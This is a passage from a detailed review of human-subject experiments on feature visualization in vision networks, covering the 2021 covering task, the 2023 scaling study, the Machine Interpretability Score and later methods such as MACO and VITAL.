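In the covering task, that advantage disappeared. The score for synthetic images was about the same in both online experiments, at 65% and 67%, but the score for natural images fell from 84% to 67%. One explanation is that people did well with photographs in the original task partly because they could match whole scenes, which doesn't help when both query images show the same scene. But the covering task may also be so hard that a real advantage would be hard to detect. When the authors did the task themselves, they scored four points higher with natural references than with synthetic ones, though that difference is within the margin of error.

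Geirhos and colleagues later suggested that their finding about processing paths might explain why participants in both papers had done better with natural images. This explanation fits the 2021 paper's online repetition of the old test, but it doesn't apply to the covering task, where online participants did equally well with both kinds of image.

### Rules that ignore the reference images

Participants without references scored 60%, so the query images must contain clues. An obvious one is that GoogLeNet learned to recognize objects, and a patch of empty sky probably hides little that its units respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that use only the query images:

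| Rule for choosing a version | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The patch is further from the centre | 49% |
| The patch hides less of the main object | 63% |
| The patch covers the region with less varied pixels | 63% |
| The patch covers the region people are less likely to look at | 61% |

For the last rule, the team used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a photograph. For the main-object rule, Zimmermann, Borowski and their co-author Wieland Brendel labelled all 180 photographs by hand. In 58 cases they were too unsure or divided to give a clear answer, often because the photograph had no single main object, so the team used random choices instead.

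The 63% for this rule is the average of the three authors' separate scores. Zimmermann and colleagues mention in the appendix that a majority vote among the three would have scored 70%, higher than online participants scored with any kind of reference image. If the majority was right in half of the 58 unclear cases, it was right in roughly 80% of the other 122. When a photograph has a clear main object, keeping it visible is usually the correct choice.

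A score of 67% therefore doesn't prove that a participant learned anything about the unit, because someone could do just as well by ignoring the references and choosing the image that left more of the main object visible. The evidence that reference images help is that participants who had them scored six or seven points higher than those who had none.

### Agreement between participants

Two groups can have the same average score and still make different choices. To compare choices trial by trial, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way that chance-corrected accuracy corrects a score:

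κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The average kappa between participants was 0.33 with natural references, which is what two people would have if they agreed on two thirds of the trials and both answers were equally popular. It was 0.29 with mixed references, 0.28 with none, 0.24 with blurred ones and 0.14 with synthetic ones. The team hypothesizes that people are more familiar with natural images and so draw more consistent information from them.

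Two people who are both right give the same answer, so accuracy alone produces some agreement. If two people are each independently right 67% of the time, they agree on 56% of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.12. Agreement among the participants with synthetic references was barely higher, so they seem to have shared few mistakes, perhaps because each person read something different into the images.

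In the group without references, by contrast, an accuracy of 60% alone would produce a kappa of only 0.04. Most of their agreement must therefore have come from shared habits, which led them to the same wrong answers as well as the same right ones. One habit was probably to choose the version that left whatever stood out in the photograph uncovered. In all five conditions, participants agreed more with the DeepGaze rule than with the rules about the centre or varied pixels. Their agreement with the DeepGaze rule was 0.40 with natural references, the highest value in the comparison.

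### Easy and hard units

Participants' accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference image, and for most units the five conditions gave similar results. On most units, participants scored close to chance or a little above it. They did very well on a few units and clearly worse than chance on one unit in the second module.

The team shows one of the easy units, from the eighth module, which seems to respond to yellow and black together. That combination is easy to spot in both the reference images and the query photographs. For the unit that people did worst on, it is hard to say what the reference images have in common, and the query photographs contain no obvious candidate for what the unit responds to.

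The size of the effect also mattered. The team measured it as the difference in activation between the two covered versions, divided by the activation of the uncovered photograph:

d = (a_high − a_low)/a_uncovered.

This value varied widely, even though every photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly. Participants tended to score higher when d was larger. The rank correlation between d and accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across conditions in the network's pooling branch, but was below 0.25 in the other branch. Even the group without references had a correlation of 0.43 in the pooling branch, so when covering part of a photograph has a large effect, the photograph itself often gives a clue as to where.

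A small d may mean that what the unit responds to is spread over much of the photograph, like a texture. A patch then lowers the average activation only slightly, wherever it is placed, so even someone who understood the unit perfectly would find it hard to say which of two patches lowered it more.

### Were the participants trying?

If participants had given the references little attention, their scores would have been similar for every kind. The team paid everyone who finished, regardless of accuracy, usually $1.95 for about six and a half minutes. Zimmermann and colleagues give five reasons, of varying strength, for thinking that people did their best.

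The most convincing evidence is that the two authors, who understood the task and had good reason to concentrate, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The six-point gap was for natural references, so careful people may be able to learn somewhat more from photographs than the online group did. Repeated exposure to the same images could also explain some of that gap.

The exclusion rules would have removed most people who guessed throughout, but they don't measure how hard the others worked on difficult trials. Response times are also only modest evidence of effort. People took six to nine seconds with references and four without, so they evidently looked at the references, but looking at nine more pictures takes time whether or not the pictures help. A few participants left comments such as "I did my best", which deserve little weight because only some people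 commented.

The last reason is that participants agreed with one another more than they would by chance, which the team takes as a sign that they used the available information. They probably did, but that information may not have come from the references, since participants who saw no references agreed with one another more than those who saw synthetic ones.

The online repetition of the 2020 test is better evidence than most of these. People recruited in the same way, under similar exclusion rules, scored 84% on it, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores in the covering task.

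### A hard task or unhelpful images?

The task was hard with every explanation the team tried. Participants scored only 66% even when nine blurred photographs each marked the important region. The people who designed the experiment never scored above 73%, even after seeing the same photographs several times. A low score with synthetic images is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to synthetic images.

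Nobody knows how high participants could score, because the experiment included no explanation already known to be good. A program that can measure the unit's activation gets every answer right, but that shows little about what a person could achieve. One way to find out would be to take units that researchers already understand in detail, such as the curve detectors in *Zoom In*, and tell participants in words what those units respond to. If they still scored around 67%, the covering task would be a poor test of any explanation. The high scores on a few units suggest that the task can work when it is clear what the unit responds to.

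The team acknowledges another limitation, that the patch's fixed size and shape restrict how precisely it can cover the part of an image that matters. Each side of the patch is 40% as long as the image's, so it hides about 16% of the photograph. In many photographs, a patch that covers a dog's eye also covers much of its face, so the experiment can't show which of the two a unit responds to. Smaller patches, or patches cut to the shape of an eye, would test the claim more directly.

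The results also come from 18 units in one network and from one method of making synthetic images. The team designed the experiment so that others could add new methods without repeating the old trials. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adapted the task for a newer method and changed the position of the second patch.

These limitations mostly affect the absolute scores. The comparison between synthetic and natural images is more reliable, because both groups were tested on the same patches, photographs and units. Synthetic images were supposed to have an advantage in tasks about causes, but people who saw them did no better than people who saw photographs. The precise version of the claim, about eyes and faces, remains unresolved, but its supporters can no longer assume that synthetic images give viewers a better causal understanding.

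*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later summary of the group's research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that feature visualization conveys no more to people than "simple baselines". This is accurate if the baselines are photographs, but participants got about one more answer in fourteen right with synthetic images than with no reference images.

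## The 2023 and 2024 studies: more models, harder questions and an automated score

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 tested only GoogLeNet, which was already a small, old network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the 2020 task on nine networks to find out whether larger and more accurate ones are easier to understand. The choice of network had very little effect on people's scores, but the scores fell sharply when the team made the questions harder.

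### Nine networks

There were two reasons to expect that scale would help. Other researchers had found that networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features as people. And according to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic units arise because a network has more features to represent than it has units, so several features share one unit. Larger networks have more units, so fewer features would need to share.

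The nine networks range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of sliding small detectors across the image, as convolutional networks do. One of the transformers and one of the convolutional networks were trained on 400 million captioned images with a method called CLIP, while their counterparts were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Another network, Robust ResNet-50, underwent adversarial training, which adds images altered to make the network misclassify them.

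The team drew 84 units from each network by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. For GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each Inception module, as the earlier studies had. In the other convolutional networks they also included normalization layers, which rescale the output of other layers. Normalization layers scored lower in a later survey, so GoogLeNet may have had a slight advantage.

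### The participants

People on Mechanical Turk did the basic task from 2020, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. Each person answered 40 real trials and five catch trials with obvious answers, and got feedback throughout. Thirty people judged each unit.

The team accepted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They excluded people who kept failing the practice trials, missed more than one catch trial, nearly always chose the same position or took an implausible amount of time. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. About 10,600 were rejected only because the person had taken part before, and the other checks removed roughly a third of the data. The scores therefore describe experienced workers who had passed the practice trials, and the general public might well do worse.

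The team designed the study to detect a gap of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units, the margin of error is about 3 points for one network's average and 4.5 points for the difference between two, so the study could easily have missed a gap of three or four points.

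### Scores by network

Zimmermann and colleagues showed each network's score in a bar chart without printed values, and summarized the results for natural images as about 80% for all nine networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives two exact values, and its control experiment casts doubt on the ranking of the networks.

| Network, smallest to largest | What sets it apart | Natural references | Synthetic references |
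|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | used in the earlier studies | highest of the nine | no significant difference from Robust ResNet-50 |
| DenseNet-201 | many more layers | about 80% | below Robust ResNet-50 |
| ResNet-50 | standard convolutional network | 83% | below Robust ResNet-50 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | adversarial training | about 80% | above all but GoogLeNet |
| Clip ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned images | about 80% | below Robust ResNet-50 |
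| WideResNet-50 | wider layers | about 80% | below Robust ResNet-50 |
| ViT-B/32 | vision transformer | 80% | not tested |
| Clip ViT-B/32 | vision transformer, captioned images | about 80% | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-B | recent convolutional design | about 80% | below Robust ResNet-50 |

(The comparisons in the last column are statistically significant except where the table says otherwise.)

Most differences between networks were not significant with natural images, and no network beat GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, did worse than GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. More accurate networks were no easier to understand from natural images, and they seemed harder to understand from synthetic ones. Networks whose decisions resembled people's more closely had no advantage either.

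Scores differed much more between individual units than between networks. The team thought a unit might be easier to understand if it responded to one spot in an image instead of a wide area, or if it responded to few images overall, but neither property explained the differences. For example, the rank correlation between a unit's score and the contrast in its feature map ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks.

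### Synthetic images beyond GoogLeNet

Natural images beat synthetic ones in all seven networks where the team tested both. The team left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because the usual method produced no coherent pictures for them. Another group had published an adaptation of the method, but one of its steps added so much noise that the procedure amounted to a random search for activating images.

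Borowski and colleagues had suspected that the standard settings made their synthetic images worse than necessary. The 2023 team found that no fixed settings worked for all networks, or sometimes even for two units in the same layer, so they tuned the procedure for each unit. A program ran the optimization for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients showed that further steps would achieve little. It also searched for the largest weight on the diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

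This makes poor settings a less convincing explanation for the 2020 result, but doesn't rule it out. The search pushes diversity as high as the activation allows, and the method's developers had warned that the diversity term can add irrelevant details. Giving that term a lower weight might have produced clearer pictures.

The result for Robust ResNet-50 suggests that part of the problem lies in the networks. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the meaningless noise that optimization tends to find, so researchers had expected it to yield cleaner feature visualizations. Participants scored substantially higher with synthetic images from the robust network than from the ordinary ResNet-50, but they still did far better with photographs.

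For almost every network, people shown natural images were right more often when they gave higher confidence ratings, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two networks. Someone looking at a feature visualization may therefore have little idea whether they have understood it. This matters more outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them whether each guess was right.

### Harder questions

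In the main experiment, the query images were almost as extreme as the references. The team ranked ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs by how strongly they activated a unit. They took the references from the top 180 and the strongly activating query images from the next 20, and chose the weakly activating images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. This selection was much stricter than in 2020, when the strongly activating query images ranked around 100th out of 50,000.

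The team then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 with the same kind of references but less extreme query images. They took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the corresponding percentile at the low end.

The last column below shows how much this changes the task. It gives the distance between the two query images in standard deviations, assuming that a unit's activations follow a normal curve.

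| Level | Strongly activating query image | Distance between query images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 1 in 6,700 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 2.1 |

Accuracy with natural images dropped sharply at the medium level and kept falling as the questions got harder. With synthetic images, it was already close to chance at the medium level, and the team did not test them further. They published these results as a chart too. A later chart plots the average scores for natural images across 14 combinations of network and setting on a scale from 60% to 90%, so natural images probably still helped somewhat in the harder versions.

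Zimmermann and colleagues describe the medium level as only slightly more difficult. The change in percentiles is tiny, but judging by the table, it removes more than a third of the distance between the two images, so some drop was to be expected. Even so, the synthetic images helped strikingly little with photographs that still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset.

Units that people understood well at the easy level did not reliably stay that way. The size of the drop had little to do with the original score, so researchers can't use an easy test to pick out the units that people understand more generally. (By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level. The team repeated the analysis with those 63 and found the same decline.)

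### Is the harder test fair?

The team considered the objection that participants might have faced questions about behaviour they had never seen, because the references always came from the extreme end of the range. If a unit's activations had a separate peak at the top, the images in that peak might show one kind of behaviour and those below it another. Someone who had studied only the images in the peak could not be expected to predict the rest.

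To check, they plotted the activations of 15 random units. Each plot had a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder query images probably reflect the same behaviour in a unit as the easy ones, so a person who understands the unit should be able to judge both.

The argument has two gaps. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder questions were about two other networks. A single hump also doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one kind of thing. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* shows a polysemantic GoogLeNet unit that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. If cats activated such a unit slightly more than cars did, and the activations varied a lot within each group, the two groups would merge into one smooth hump. The nine references might then all show cats while the query image at the 95th percentile showed a car.

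A participant would get that question wrong through no fault of their own, because the nine pictures of cats leave out something the unit does. That omission is a flaw in the explanation, so the test is a reasonable way to find out whether a unit's top images describe its behaviour. It is a less reasonable test of how well people reason from those images.

By definition, 98% of photographs fall between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so someone who does well only at the easy level can predict a unit's response to only a very small share of its inputs. They may call the unit a dog detector after seeing its top images and be right about those images, but have little idea how it will respond to a typical photograph. Borowski and colleagues had warned in 2020 that less extreme images might give different results, and this experiment showed how different they could be.

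The study had no explanation already known to be good, so it is unknown how well anyone could do on the harder questions. The 2021 covering task also lacked such an explanation. The team also acknowledges that both methods explain single units. If a network spreads a feature across many units, no picture of one unit will explain that feature well.

### From participants to a program

Human-subject studies are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and the team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and $25,000. They released their data, including every choice, confidence rating and response time, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, and hoped that others would use it to build an automated substitute for the human tests.

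Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) were among the first to try, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their program compares each query image with the nine strongly activating references and picks the query image closest to any of them. It uses LPIPS, an established measure of how similar two images look. They then checked whether the program picked the same images as the participants. In the early layers of ResNet-50, agreement reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so they limited most of their analysis to an early layer.

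When Klindt and colleagues gave the program less extreme images, its accuracy fell, as people's had. The decline in human scores was therefore probably due at least partly to the images, not just to tired or careless participants. Photographs further from the top of the ranking seem to have less in common with one another.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published a more accurate substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score is the probability, calculated with a simple formula, that a viewer judging by visual similarity would choose the right query image.

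The program uses DreamSim, a newer similarity measure. DreamSim passes two images through several vision networks, turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

For a query image q and a set of reference images E, the program first averages the similarity f between q and each reference:

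s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over all e in E.

It then works out how much more the query image resembles the strongly activating references E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻. It does this for the correct query image q⁺ and the incorrect one q⁻:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).

If Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, similarity points to the right answer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability,

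p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

and the unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The constant α controls how quickly a difference in similarity becomes near-certainty. The team set it using 5% of the units in the human dataset, so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's.

The paper gives α as 0.16. If the program multiplied by α, p could never exceed 66%, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1 and Δ₊ − Δ₋ is therefore at most 4. But the paper reports scores of up to 99%, which make sense if the program divides by 0.16. The following example, with invented similarities, does the same.

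| | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query image | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Incorrect query image | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

Here Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, and σ(1.875) is about 0.87, so the program gives the correct choice a probability of 87%. A second trial with a difference of 0.05 would give 58%. A third with a difference of −0.08, where similarity favors the wrong image, would give 38%. The average of the three is 61%, and a unit with that score would be hard to understand from these references.

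### Agreement with people

Across the units in the 2023 dataset, the program's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.80. Even a perfect program could not reach 1, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and varies considerably by chance. A unit that people judge correctly 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 73% or 87% in a sample of 30. The team estimated a ceiling of about 0.82 by simulating 30 random answers for each unit at its measured success rate. The program is so close to this ceiling that any improvement would be hard to detect with the existing data.

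The correlation between the averages for networks was even higher, at 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 14 averages include several settings for two of the networks. If these were the harder versions of the task, any sensible measure should give them lower scores. In the earlier workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tried two older similarity measures, DISTS and LPIPS. For single units, DISTS reached a correlation of 0.70 and LPIPS only about 0.50. LPIPS still reached 0.98 for the averages, so only the comparison of single units separates a good substitute from a mediocre one.

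The team also tested the score on units that no participant had seen. They calculated it for the remaining units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each. The high groups averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Then 236 people on Mechanical Turk did the usual task with these units. Accuracy was highest on the high-scoring units and lowest on the low-scoring ones, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. It was also close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85 for single units.

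Choosing units from the two ends of the range tends to raise a correlation, so 0.85 doesn't mean the score worked better here than on the original data. But the team made its predictions before collecting the answers, so the predictions could have turned out wrong. For this task and these kinds of image, the program is a good substitute for a group of participants.

### A survey of 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated score to rate more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same survey with paid human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

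The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, this time with units from all but its first and last layers, so the team's choice of layers in 2023 can't be the only reason for its lead. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study found no such relationship for natural images, but it tested only nine networks.

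The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network, and the networks differed mainly in how many units scored very poorly. In some networks, the scores formed a second cluster just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A low average therefore often means that the network contains a group of units whose top images have nothing visible in common, rather than that every unit is a little harder to understand.

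Wider layers, which have more units, also tended to score higher. This fits the idea that features share units when a layer has more features than units, but the team notes that width may correlate with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

The team tracked the average score of a ResNet-50 as it trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training photographs. The score was above chance before training, apparently because many of the untrained units responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then slowly declined while the network became more accurate, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of progress. The team suggests that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

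In an untrained network, a unit that responds to blue images may be easy to understand and get a high score, but it does nothing useful.

### Similarity and understanding

The program measures how much each query image resembles each reference and averages the results. It doesn't combine clues from several references or identify what a unit responds to, such as stripes or snouts. Even so, it predicts people's scores about as well as the data allow.

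This doesn't prove that people do the same thing. A participant may decide that the unit responds to stripes, look for stripes and choose the image that DreamSim also rates as most similar. DreamSim draws on networks that have learned to recognize objects, and on many human judgments, so it can rate two dogs of different breeds in different poses as alike. For a clear unit, whose top images obviously share something, judging similarity and understanding the unit may be nearly the same thing.

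But if a program can match people's accuracy without understanding the unit, a high score is not evidence that people understand it. Participants may still understand the unit, but the easy version of the task gives them almost no opportunity to show it.

Two other results fit this reading. People did poorly in the covering task, where comparing whole images helps little, and in the harder versions of the 2023 task, where the query images have less in common with the references. These tasks are also difficult for other reasons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

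The team also applied the program, unchanged, to synthetic references, and it again came close to people's averages for the networks, with a correlation of 0.95. The program's averages were roughly between 0.55 and 0.70, far below those for photographs. So a viewer who knows nothing about the units and only compares images would also do worse with synthetic references. This supports the earlier objection that the task favours photographs, but it doesn't settle the matter, because synthetic images that showed the wrong features would produce the same result.

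Nobody has shown that the program and people succeed on the same trials. The 2024 study compared their average scores for each unit, and a program and a person can have the same average while missing different questions. Klindt and colleagues compared individual choices and found only moderate agreement, though they used a weaker similarity measure.

This matters because the paper, which opens with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", suggests developing a version of the score that could help train networks to be interpretable. Such training would reward units whose most extreme images look alike. A network could achieve that without becoming easier to predict on ordinary photographs, perhaps by keeping the simple colour detectors that gave ResNet-50 its highest score after one epoch. Researchers would need to test such a network with people again, preferably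 on harder questions.

### Measures that disagree with people

Other automated measures have done much worse. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) studied three kinds of saliency map for a network that recognizes emotions in faces. The experimenters first showed the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest, then revealed more in steps, up to 60%. At each step, 62 people on Mechanical Turk said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know.

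People recognized the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The differences were clearest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. For the automated measure, Biessmann and Refiano gave the same partly hidden photographs to the network and checked how well it recognized the emotion. The resulting ranking was not stable, and in some cases the plain gradient, the worst method for people, scored best.

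The two results are compatible because the two programs measure different things. The Machine Interpretability Score simulates the judgments of a person looking at an explanation. It uses a similarity measure tuned to human judgments, and its developers checked it against human answers in the same task. Biessmann and Refiano's automated measure records how the network under study responds to the pixels that remain, and there is no particular reason to expect a person to need the same pixels as the network.

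The human ranking is not necessarily the better measure of an explanation, either. If a map leaves the mouth visible, people will recognize a smile whether or not the network used the mouth. Their accuracy measures how recognizable the remaining pixels are, which can differ from how faithfully the map describes the network.

Researchers continue to look for substitutes because tests with people are slow. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average for two neurons. The newer substitutes often assess more than which image is more similar. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to judge whether a neuron responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones, and checks the approach with a separate prediction task. *Mechanistic understanding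 and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automated measures of how clear a unit's example images are and whether they contain several themes, and compares the measures with people's perceptions.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small blinded study in which four people and two AI models rated sets of synthetic images for 100 features. Both groups rated the same visualization method highest. This agreement is encouraging, but the raters judged how clear the images looked and described what they had in common. They did not have to predict anything about the network, so their ratings could not show whether a clear image was misleading.

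The 2024 team tested the Machine Interpretability Score against answers from people who had compared only pictures, but the score has since been applied to other kinds of data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses it on vision networks, language models and recordings of neurons from the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects. For the language models, the items are single words, and the similarity of two words is calculated from the numbers that another language model, GPT-2 small, uses to represent them.

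## Improved visualization methods and the limits of an optimised image

The experiments of 2020, 2021 and 2023 all used synthetic images made with the 2017 method, tuned to varying degrees, so their poor results might be due to that method. In later human-subject studies, two newer methods both did better than the old one. There is also an argument that no method can fully succeed, because the image that maximizes a unit's activation does not determine most of the unit's behaviour.

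### Fixing the magnitudes

The 2017 method represents an image as a sum of waves. Coarse waves carry broad areas of light and dark, while fine waves carry edges, texture and static. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method makes coarse waves easier to strengthen, but the program can still change the magnitude and phase of every wave.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Thomas Fel, Thibaut Boissin and colleagues, attributes the 2017 method's failure on newer networks to excess high-frequency patterns (very fine detail) in the images it produces. The team used the method to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The team did not see this excess in older networks such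 as VGG. In modern networks, it persisted however many random shifts and rotations they used.

Their alternative, MACO, takes the magnitudes out of the program's control. It sets each wave's magnitude to the average for natural photographs and optimizes only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))], with r = average of |F(x)| over photographs x.

Here F splits an image into waves, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, a is the unit's activation, and E averages over random changes τ. Fixing the magnitudes stops the program from raising the activation by strengthening the fine waves, however deep the network is. It should also remove little recognizable content, since experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The constraint replaces the regularizer, and the only random changes left are added noise and a crop to about a quarter of the image.

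Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint has a drawback, because an informative visualization may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to reveal that a network relies on something spurious. They also stress that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain a network well.

### The MACO study

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid them $1.40 for about seven minutes. Each person did 57 trials of the covering task from 2021, choosing which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activated a unit more. One group saw four images per unit made with the 2017 method. A second group saw four plain MACO images, and a third saw four MACO images with a transparency mask, which fades out areas that mattered little during the optimization. A control group saw no reference images.

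In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues had tested 18 channels in GoogLeNet's hidden layers, and training doesn't specify what such channels should respond to. Fel and colleagues instead tested output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet class. They chose 19 classes, including peacock, broccoli, computer mouse and three breeds of dog, and tested each in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the reference images can look for the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. The word "peacock" would often have helped just as much, so the study mainly tests whether people can recognize a class in its synthetic image.

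The studies also placed the second patch differently. The 2021 study put it wherever it left the activation highest. When Fel and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with 42 people, even the control group was right 83% of the time, because the second patch often covered only background. The 2021 control group was right 60% of the time, so the task is evidently much easier when the unit stands for an object in the photograph. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

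The analysis covered 174 people, after excluding 17 who had scored significantly below chance, which meant 21 or fewer correct answers in 57 trials. If all 191 people had guessed throughout, only about six would have scored that low, so some of the 17 probably misunderstood the question. Excluding people for low scores raises the averages, and it could distort the comparison if one group lost more people than the others.

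The paper shows the accuracies in a chart and gives the differences between groups in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The table converts these differences into percentages for three possible control scores. The percentages are only approximate illustrations, because the team's analysis also allowed for differences between participants and between classes.

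| Reference images | Log-odds above control | If control scored 50% | If control scored 60% | If control scored 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 56% | 66% | 75% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 72% | 79% | 85% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group with the 2017 images. The MACO group without the mask scored slightly higher than the one with it, but not significantly. So for output units, the 2017 method was partly responsible for the poor results.

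Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2017 method and the control condition, but the difference they measured was close to the 2021 result. It was 0.26 in log-odds, and the 2021 rise from 60% to 67% is 0.30. With a standard error of about 0.13, their estimate is roughly two standard errors above zero, and it missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both studies are consistent with a small benefit from the 2017 images.

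The team also concludes, on thinner evidence, that MACO helps people understand deeper networks while the 2017 method does not. If MACO works by solving a problem specific to newer networks, its advantage should be larger for ResNet50 and the vision transformer than for VGG16. But a statistical model that let the advantage vary between networks fitted no better than one that kept it constant, although the two were nearly tied. The vision transformer was the hardest network overall, but that might be due to its query images as much as its visualizations.

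No group saw photographs as references, so the study can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found in 2020.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing activation

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the network's responses to real images instead of maximizing an activation. It uses 50 real images, which are random photographs of the class for an output unit, or the small patches of photographs that most activate a hidden unit. The program records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to each image, sorts each channel's values from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted values across the 50 images. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its own sorted values match those averages. A pattern repeated all over the synthetic image would produce too many high values, so the program avoids such repetition unless the real images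 have it too.

Matching everything in the photographs would also copy irrelevant details, such as the grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit. For hidden units, VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. Separating causes from accompanying details thus depends on these estimates, whereas the original argument for synthetic images was that optimization does this.

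In the first of two human studies by Görgün and colleagues, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name or a hidden unit's most activating patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. The comparison with patches favours VITAL because it builds its images to resemble such patches. The descriptions are better evidence because participants did not know the class. A program compared their descriptions with the class name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that works only for output units.

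In the second study, 42 people did the covering task with four output units and nine randomly chosen hidden units from ResNet50.

| Reference images | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not available |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| 2017 method | 90% | 87% |

People scored 87% on hidden units with the 2017 method, but only 67% with the same method in 2021, so this version of the task must have been much easier. With no control group reported, nobody knows how much of the 87% came from the reference images. If people could have scored 83% without them, as in the MACO pilot, the 2017 images added only four points.

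The differences between methods are also uncertain. The percentages for hidden units are consistent with each person giving three answers per method, for a total of 126 per method. If so, people made six errors with VITAL and 14 with MACO, a gap of six percentage points with a margin of error of about seven. For output units, the gap is only three answers out of 42. VITAL may well be better than MACO, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

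Like the MACO study, the VITAL study had no group that saw photographs. That omission matters more here because VITAL needs a unit's most activating patches to make an image, so anyone who can run it could show people those patches instead.

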